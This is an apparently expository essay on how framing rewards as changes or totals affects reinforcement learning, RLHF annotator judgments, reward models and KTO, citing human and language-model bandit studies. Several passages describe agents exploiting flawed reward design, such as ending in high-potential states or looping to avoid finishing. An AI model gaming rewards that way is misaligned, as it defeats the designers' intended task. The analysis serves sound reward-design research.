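When episodes differ in length, the zero point of the total can affect which plan earns more. Suppose a town has 20 beds. One plan adds eight and finishes after two years, and another adds three and runs for three years. If φ counts only the extra beds, the first plan earns 16 and the second 9. If φ counts all the beds, the first earns 2 × 28 = 56 and the second 3 × 23 = 69. If the reward is instead the change in φ, without discounting, the first plan earns 8 and the second 3 on either count. When all episodes have the same length, moving the zero point adds the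 same amount to every return, so it can't change the order.

Potential-based shaping has its own difficulty with endings. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that shaping changes the return of an episode of H steps by

γ^H·φ(s_H) − φ(s_0)

The last state depends on the agent's actions, so the agent can gain by ending in a high-potential state, even without completing the task. The standard remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set φ to zero in every terminal state. This has the same effect as the final charge that reconciled changes with totals in the three-year example.

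*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode gives the same return to every finite path that misses the goal, so the shaping rewards no longer distinguish a near miss from a bad failure. The paper keeps nonzero potentials at the end, which has a stronger effect on learning speed but gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That may be sensible during training, but the designer then has to judge the resulting policy by the original reward.

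Developers who train language models often normalise the reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For a single prompt, the normalised rewards are the same whether the original reward is the change or the total. Answers that gain 5, 8 and 11 beds, and so end with 25, 28 and 31, get normalised rewards of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both cases.

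Preferences are less likely to keep their order when rewards are compared between prompts. Suppose a model has to settle on either brief or detailed answers. Brief answers score 1 point more on two prompts, and detailed answers score 100 points more on a third. If each group contains equal numbers of both, the better style gets +1 and the worse style −1, however large the gap. Brief answers win by two prompts to one, although they are 98 points behind in total. Dividing by the spread causes this reversal, since subtracting the average alone would leave the detailed answers well ahead.

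Dividing by the group's spread can also misorder answers to one prompt when rewards are random and groups are small. Suppose one kind of answer always scores 26, and another scores 27 four times in five and 12 otherwise, for an average of 24. In a group with one answer of each kind, the higher score becomes +1 and the lower becomes −1, however far apart they are. The second kind scores higher 80% of the time, so its normalised reward averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, despite its lower average score. Larger groups weaken this effect because their spread varies less.

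### People who learn from relative payoffs

People seem to normalise rewards in a similar way. Psychologists study this with bandit tasks, in which participants repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. Earlier work, including *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), indicated that judging outcomes against their context helps people learn to avoid losses but leaves them with inconsistent preferences.

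Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people learn about options presented in fixed pairs. Participants could win €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another, and they could lose the same amounts in two further pairs. In every pair, one option produced the win or loss 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants then chose between options from all the pairs, without feedback.

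The better 10-cent option pays 7.5 cents on average and the worse €1 option pays 25 cents, but participants chose the 10-cent option in 71% of the test choices that included it and the €1 option in only 41% of those that included it. They also chose the 10-cent option more often when choosing directly between the two. Similarly, they chose the better of the two options that could lose 10 cents, which loses money on average, more often than the worse of the two that could win 10 cents, which makes money on average.

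In the model that fitted best, people learn from a mixture of absolute and relative rewards:

R = ω·R_relative + (1 − ω)·R_absolute

The relative reward is 1 for the good outcome in a pair and 0 for the bad one, so avoiding a loss of 10 cents counts as much as winning €1. If ω is the weight on relative rewards and absolute rewards are measured in euros, the better 10-cent option has a learned value of 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), while the worse €1 option has a value of 0.25. A modest weight on relative rewards, above about 0.26, is therefore enough to give the 10-cent option the higher value and reverse the order.

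Relative rewards make it easier to choose well within a pair. The two 10-cent options differ by 5 cents on average, and the two €1 options by 50 cents. A learner that chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each euro of difference adding 5 to the log-odds of choosing the better option, would pick the better €1 option 92% of the time but the better 10-cent option only 56% of the time. After rescaling, both differences are 0.5, and the learner would pick the better option in each pair 92% of the time. Participants did somewhat better with the larger stakes, but the gap was smaller than it would be for a learner that used only absolute rewards.

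A learner that has kept only relative values has trouble comparing options from different pairs. The pairs have different baselines and scales, and the learner can't convert the relative values back to absolute ones.

Later experiments suggest that the pattern is common. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) reports six experiments with narrow and wide ranges of payoffs, in which the absolute model fitted worst on average. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of suboptimal choices in samples from 11 countries, and ordinary risk aversion could not explain them.

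The explanation is less settled. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) proposes that people get an internal reward for reaching a goal, such as picking the option that wins. In one of its data sets, participants chose correctly only 40% of the time when choosing between the best option from a losing pair and the worst from a winning pair. Both the paper's model and one that rescales payoffs fitted these choices adequately.

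### Language models that read a record of payoffs

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave language models a text-based bandit task. Eight slot machines paid averages of $15 to $36, in $3 steps, and were presented in fixed pairs of neighbours ($15 with $18, $21 with $24, and so on). After each of 20 learning rounds, the prompt listed what both machines in the pair had paid. The models then chose between the machines in each of the 28 possible pairs, with the full record of payouts still in the prompt.

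Two of the four models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, learned well enough for further analysis. In the last round for each pair, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better machine 99% of the time and Llama 2 70B picked it 82% of the time. The table shows the results for new pairs in which the better machine had been the worse one in its old pair, for example the $21 machine against the $18 one.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $3 apart | GPT-4 Turbo, $15 apart | Llama 2 70B, $3 apart | Llama 2 70B, $15 apart |
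|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 14% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Payoffs and the difference between them | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Payoffs on separate lines | 82% | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Payoffs, with a request to estimate each machine's payoff first | 92% | 100% | 84% | 97% |

(The figures are the share of choices for the better-paying machine, and those for $3 are averages over three pairs.)

Chance variation in the payoffs can't explain the low figures. The payoffs had a standard deviation of only $1, so after five rounds a $3 gap is nearly five standard errors. Forgetting can't explain them either, because the amounts were in the prompt.

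The second row comes closer to a test of changes against totals than most experiments on language models do. In this version, the record also included the difference between two machines' payoffs, for instance that one paid $19, "which is 4 dollars more than" the other. All the amounts were still there, and the difference could have been calculated from the original version, but adding it made both models much worse at comparing machines from different pairs. The baseline here is the other machine's payoff rather than a starting state, so the result may not carry over to "five more beds" and "25 beds".

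*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), a broader study by the same researchers, covered five bandit tasks and four models. Stating the differences between payoffs raised accuracy on the trained pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on the final test from 77.1% to 73.4%. The fitted weight on relative rewards doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. One task included a machine that always paid $26 and another that paid $27 80% of the time and $12 otherwise. In that task, the models tended to favour machines that won most rounds over machines that paid more on average.

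Llama 2 70B improved slightly on the final test, although performance dropped on average. The models favoured the winners of the old pairs significantly more than a payoff maximiser would in four of the five tasks when the prompt stated the differences, but in only two when it gave payoffs alone.

Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a model with no training on instructions or human ratings. On one task, it chose machines with the higher relative value 61% of the time when shown payoffs alone and 91% of the time when the differences were stated. A payoff maximiser would have done so 62.5% of the time. Training on human ratings therefore isn't necessary for this bias. Gemma may have learned it from human writing, which often compares things with whatever is next to them.

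These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts asked for a choice without an explanation. The bias nearly disappeared when the models had to estimate the payoffs, which newer reasoning models may do without being asked. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, reasoning models chose much like a payoff maximiser. Repeating the slot-machine task with such models, with and without reasoning, would show whether the bias is gone or the models still have it and correct for it by calculating the payoffs.

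## Reward models learned from human comparisons

A designer who writes a reward function decides whether it counts changes or totals. Many developers avoid writing one by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask human annotators which of two outputs is better, train a reward model on the answers, and then train an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Nobody explicitly chooses between changes and totals in this process, but annotators' judgments may depend on which description they read, and the reward model can learn this dependence.

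Suppose annotators compare plans an AI assistant wrote for the town with 20 hospital beds. A description can affect the result at four stages.

| Stage | How the description can enter |
|---|---|
| What the annotator sees | One plan promises "5 more beds", the other "a total of 23 beds" |
| What question the annotator answers | "Which plan is better?" or "Which plan achieves more?" |
| What the reward model fits | One score for each text, or one score for each outcome whatever the wording |
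| What the reward model scores later | Plans in a wording that was rare in the comparisons |

### When the effect of a description cancels

Let plan A have a true score of 1.0 and plan B a true score of 0.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators prefer A with a probability of 0.60. Now suppose that describing the result as a change adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the score of any plan. If both plans use change descriptions, the difference is

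(1.0 + 0.5) − (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.4

and the probability stays at 0.60. If only B uses one, the difference is 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1 and the probability falls to 0.475, so a small majority prefers the worse plan.

Comparisons within one description therefore recover the true order, but they contain no information about the bonus, because it cancels. A reward model would fit such data equally well if it added 0.5 to the score of every change description, added nothing, or subtracted 3. The gap between its scores for the two kinds of text then depends on how the network happens to generalise, and this gap matters when the model has to score a mixed pair. Leaving mixed pairs out of the training data keeps the annotators' bias out, but it doesn't make the reward model reliable on those pairs.

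Mixed pairs do little harm if the wording is unrelated to the content. Suppose the developer fits one score to each outcome, ignoring the wording, and A and B have the bonus equally often. A wins 71% of comparisons when it has the bonus and 47.5% when B has it. The average, 59.3%, corresponds to a score difference of 0.38, close to the true 0.4. If only B ever has the bonus, and has it in half of the comparisons, A wins 53.7% overall and the fitted difference shrinks to 0.15. If B has it in every comparison, the fitted order reverses.

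All this assumes that the bonus is the same for every outcome. In the earlier example, an ambulance was worth two beds under total descriptions and ten under change descriptions. The change description in effect added eight points to the ambulance and nothing to the beds, so the effect doesn't cancel even when both options are described as changes. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise. If one developer used only total descriptions and another used only change descriptions, their reward models could rank the same outcomes differently.

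The AI system that learns from these scores can usually choose the wording as well as the plan. With a fixed bonus, its best output is plan A described as a change, which scores 1.5. It still picks the better plan, but it also learns to describe every plan as a change. If it has only the resulting total for A and only the change for B, it will offer B, which scores 1.1, over A, which scores 1.0.

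### Two models of how people compare behaviour

In games and robotics, annotators often compare short clips, or segments, of an agent's behaviour. An annotator might judge a segment by what happened during it, or by how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened from the first state to the last.

Most algorithms assume that annotators add up the rewards within the segment, which gives its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that annotators respond to regret instead. Let V*(s) be the highest return the agent can expect from state s onwards. If every action has a predictable result, then

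regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

The total in the bracket is what the agent has collected plus the most it can still collect. The baseline, V*(start), is the most it could have collected from the beginning. Regret is the baseline minus the total, so a segment of perfect play has zero regret.

Suppose an agent loses one point with every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V*(start) = −5. One segment shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away.

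| Segment | Partial return | V*(end) | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −7 | −9 | 4 |

If annotators judge by partial return, they should split evenly. If they judge by regret, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 98% will prefer the first segment.

Both segments start in the same place, so ranking them by regret gives the same order as ranking them by the best total still possible. When segments start in different places, the two rankings can conflict. An agent that starts ten steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it has a best total of −10 and no regret. One that starts three steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction has a regret of 4 but a higher best total of −7, because it is still closer to the goal.

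Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within its clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return. The second has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

When outcomes are partly random, regret depends on each action's expected result, not its actual result. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins, although that clip has a high partial return. A third model, the change in expected return, still uses the formula above, so the win raises the clip's score.

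To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited annotators online and taught them a grid-world game. A delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses points with each move. Regret predicted the annotators' comparisons better than partial return did, and reward functions fitted with the regret model tended to produce better driving.

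They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not be. One reason is that a constant added to every reward can cancel, as the description bonus did. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the partial return of any two-step segment by 4, so no comparison between such segments changes. But each step towards the goal now earns +1 instead of −1, so the optimal policy is to never reach the goal.

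The other main reason is that choosing between risky actions requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are, and a ranking doesn't show this. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives either +11 or −10, with equal chances. Annotators who always prefer the higher partial return will rank +11 first, 0 second and −10 last. They would give the same ranking if the win were +9, although the risky action is better than the safe one on average in the first case (+0.5) and worse in the second (−0.5). Occasional annotator errors help, because their frequency shows how far apart the outcomes are.

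### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if annotators respond to regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm learns each step's advantage and treats it as a reward. A step's advantage is the amount by which the action changes the expected return compared with the best available action. The algorithm fits a number to each step so that the sums over segments predict the comparisons. Regret is already a sum over steps, so the fitted number is the step's negated regret, which is its advantage. In the walking example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

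In theory, mistaking advantages for rewards does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages behaves as well as one that maximises the true reward. Using advantages as rewards is equivalent to potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. In simulations, agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

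Adding a constant 1.5 to the reward for every step means that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. This does not change comparisons between segments of equal length, but the agent can now gain 1 each time it steps away and back, so it has no reason to finish.

In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters in 1,080 training runs, with simulated annotators and 90 small grid worlds. They predicted that an agent would avoid finishing if some loop earned a positive total, and would hurry to finish if every loop lost points. In 75 runs, the agent performed differently from one that simply took the action with the highest advantage, and 73 of those differences went the predicted way. Knox and colleagues recommend adding segments that continue after the task is over, with a reward of zero for each further step, to give the algorithm a fixed zero point.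 In their tests, this moved the learned advantages of the best actions closer to zero, though not all the way.

Language models mostly avoid this problem because annotators usually compare single replies, and training treats each reply as a complete task. The reply with the highest score is then the right one to give, whether the score is a reward or an advantage. If developers added up scores over a whole conversation, an arbitrary constant in the scores would favour longer or shorter conversations.

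### Influencing how annotators compare

A developer whose algorithm assumes one model could try to make annotators follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- displaying each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number
- training people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, then collecting comparisons either in the same game or in a new one about a spaceship
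- changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The table shows the share of people's choices that each model predicted correctly, assuming that people make no random errors.

| Method | People per group | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
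|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39 to 43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. This agrees with the 2022 findings and helps to explain why people were easier to move towards partial return, since they started further from it. The display had large effects in both directions. People in the regret group saw the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves so far, and the difference between them, labelled "opportunity cost", which comes close to stating a baseline, a total and a change together. But a developer can't calculate these numbers without already knowing the reward function, so the method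 is only a proof of concept.

The training results are harder to interpret because the trained groups also answered a different question. People who had learned about partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far", which is more a calculation than a preference. Their agreement with the rule they had learned averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for regret. Training for regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and people in that group reported more difficulty concentrating.

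Changing the question raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points and had no clear effect on regret. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, neither of two alternative questions significantly moved people towards its intended model. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to promote the change in expected return but moved people towards regret. Developers therefore can't assume that a question measures what its wording suggests.

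All groups were very small except those in the display experiment. Ten people produced nearly 500 comparisons, and the significance tests treat each comparison as independent, although one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. The larger differences are probably real, but their size could easily differ with other participants.

Annotators can also follow the intended model without improving the learned reward. After people were trained to choose by partial return in the same game, their choices fitted the model well, but the reward functions learned from those choices often led to poor driving. The likely cause was again the arbitrary constant. Results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early and the other did not.

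### How much annotators react to wording

Outside such games, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers must look for inconsistencies in what annotators say. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, because people often answer questions they have no settled view on. One annotator in a widely used dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

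To study framing, researchers used a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The average ratings for each pair complicate this result.

| Subject of the request | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
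|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. For the app, large differences were almost as common, but they went both ways and nearly cancelled, which looks more like noise than a framing effect. Nobody in this dataset rated an identical request twice, so we can't subtract the disagreement that would occur even if the wording stayed the same. The reactor requests may also not be equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, and a single researcher decided that the difference didn't matter.

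Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which only 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average shift was 17.7 points, but the effect was significant for only one of the two pairs. Two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more on either pair, so they must account for much of the average. The survey is weak evidence even for an effect of rewording, and neither it nor the dataset compares changes with totals.

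Noise and framing affect a reward model differently, and this matters more than whether they look alike in the data. If a fifth of annotators answer at random and the rest choose the better reply 90% of the time, the better reply still wins 82% of comparisons and is ranked higher. But if annotators consistently rate replies with alarming vocabulary as more harmful, the reward model will learn to penalise that vocabulary.

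One possible response is to remove inconsistent annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues, who tried this, acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering produces better reward models. In their study, it changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, because the annotators they removed tended to give lower harm ratings. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones could score as inconsistent.

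### How much trained reward models react to wording

Researchers can test a finished reward model much more thoroughly than they can test a person, because its scores don't change with repetition or fatigue. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every entry in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 words and word fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

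Good words scored higher as answers to the positive questions, and bad words as answers to the negative one. The question's wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. In nine of the ten models, when the question asked for the best thing, scores rose steeply from mildly positive words to very positive ones but changed less between mildly and very negative words. When the question asked for the worst thing, scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, although only five of the ten models showed this individually.

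Christian and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people chose between two holidays, one with striking advantages and drawbacks and one that was average in every way. People tend to pick the striking one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues suggest that if developers only ask annotators which reply is better, their reward models may distinguish poorly among bad replies, and safety depends on that distinction. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on answers to which reply is worse.

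The result isn't a violation of description invariance. "Best" and "worst" ask for different things, and the models' scores for the two questions weren't mirror images partly because many entries, such as fragments of computer code, are bad answers to both. The published scores do contain a cleaner case, however. One model based on Llama 3.2 gave these scores to answers to the "greatest thing" question:

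| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| LOVE | 3.25 |
| opportunity | 2.41 |
| love | 2.28 |

Writing "love" in capital letters raises its score from below that of "opportunity" to above it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the difference in score between the two spellings would predict that annotators prefer "LOVE" to "love" 72% of the time. Most of the models also gave higher scores to more common words. After Christian and colleagues allowed for how positive each word was, this tendency remained significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

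Reward models normally score whole replies, so *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test than single words. It rewrites prompts and replies in ways that preserve their meaning or their correct ranking. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate, and on some rewrites they did worse than chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, even to other kinds of rewriting. The same training could teach a reward model to score "gains 5 beds" and "ends with 25 beds" similarly, which comparisons within one description don't do. The prompt would have to state the baseline, or the reward model would learn to ignore a real difference.

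### A reference point in the training loss

One training method takes its name from the psychologists who studied framing. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't need comparisons or a separate reward model. People only label single answers as good or bad. For each answer, the method calculates

r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

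and compares it with a reference point z, which measures how far the model has drifted from the original on average. Training then tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for good answers

σ(β(z − r)) for bad answers

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The curve has the same diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses as prospect theory's value function. Developers can also give bad answers more weight than good ones, which resembles loss aversion.

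The gains and losses in KTO are changes in how likely the model is to give an answer. If the model has become twice as likely to give it, r is 0.69, and with z at 0.30 this counts as a gain of 0.39. The formula doesn't refer to money or hospital beds, so a model trained with KTO needn't prefer a sure gain of 500 or gamble to avoid a loss. Its choices also needn't stay the same when "you gain 500" is reworded as "you end with 1,500". KTO's name describes only the shape of the training objective, so the stability of the resulting preferences has to be tested.

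Wording affects the labels in a way that comparisons partly avoid. Suppose people approve of a plan when its score, plus some noise, exceeds 0.8. Plans A and B, with scores of 1.0 and 0.6, then get approval from 55% and 45% of people. If both plans use the description that adds 0.5 to their scores, approval rises to 67% and 57%. A still ranks above B, and a comparison between them would be unaffected, but most people now label both plans as good. The labels are therefore comparable only if the annotators share a standard that doesn't depend on the description.

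### Collecting comparisons that survive redescription

The simplest precaution is to give annotators the baseline, the change and the total for each option, in the same format. If the outputs come from a language model and vary too much for this, the developer can have a sample rewritten both as changes and as totals, and choose at random which version annotators see. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the bonus, which kept the fitted difference near its true value in the example above. The sample should include mixed pairs, because the size of the bonus can be estimated only from these. The developer can fit the bonus as a separate term, like an advantage for the option shown first, and leave it out when scoring. A single term won't be enough if the bonus varies between outcomes, so it is worth estimating it separately for different goods.

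Annotators should also see some identical pairs twice, with a gap in between. Without these repeats, one can't tell whether a changed answer comes from the wording, which was the main gap in the evidence from harm ratings. It also helps to ask some annotators which option is worse. If the choice of question doesn't affect answers, the share who call A better and the share who call A worse will add up to 100%. Shares of 60% and 50% would mean that at least 10 answers in 100 depend on which question people got.

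When people compare clips of behaviour, the question they are asked and the algorithm that learns from their answers should be based on the same assumption about how they judge the clips. People seem to lean towards regret unprompted, so an algorithm that assumes regret is often the better choice, though it is harder to run because it must estimate V* for each candidate reward function. A developer who keeps the simpler assumption should include clips that end early, so that the comparisons determine the zero point. If both clips in a pair start in the same state, judging positions does not conflict with judging progress.

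Small pilot studies will miss most of these effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 47.5%, as in the first example, a developer needs about 250 independent answers under each description. If each annotator answers many questions, the number has to be higher, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated.
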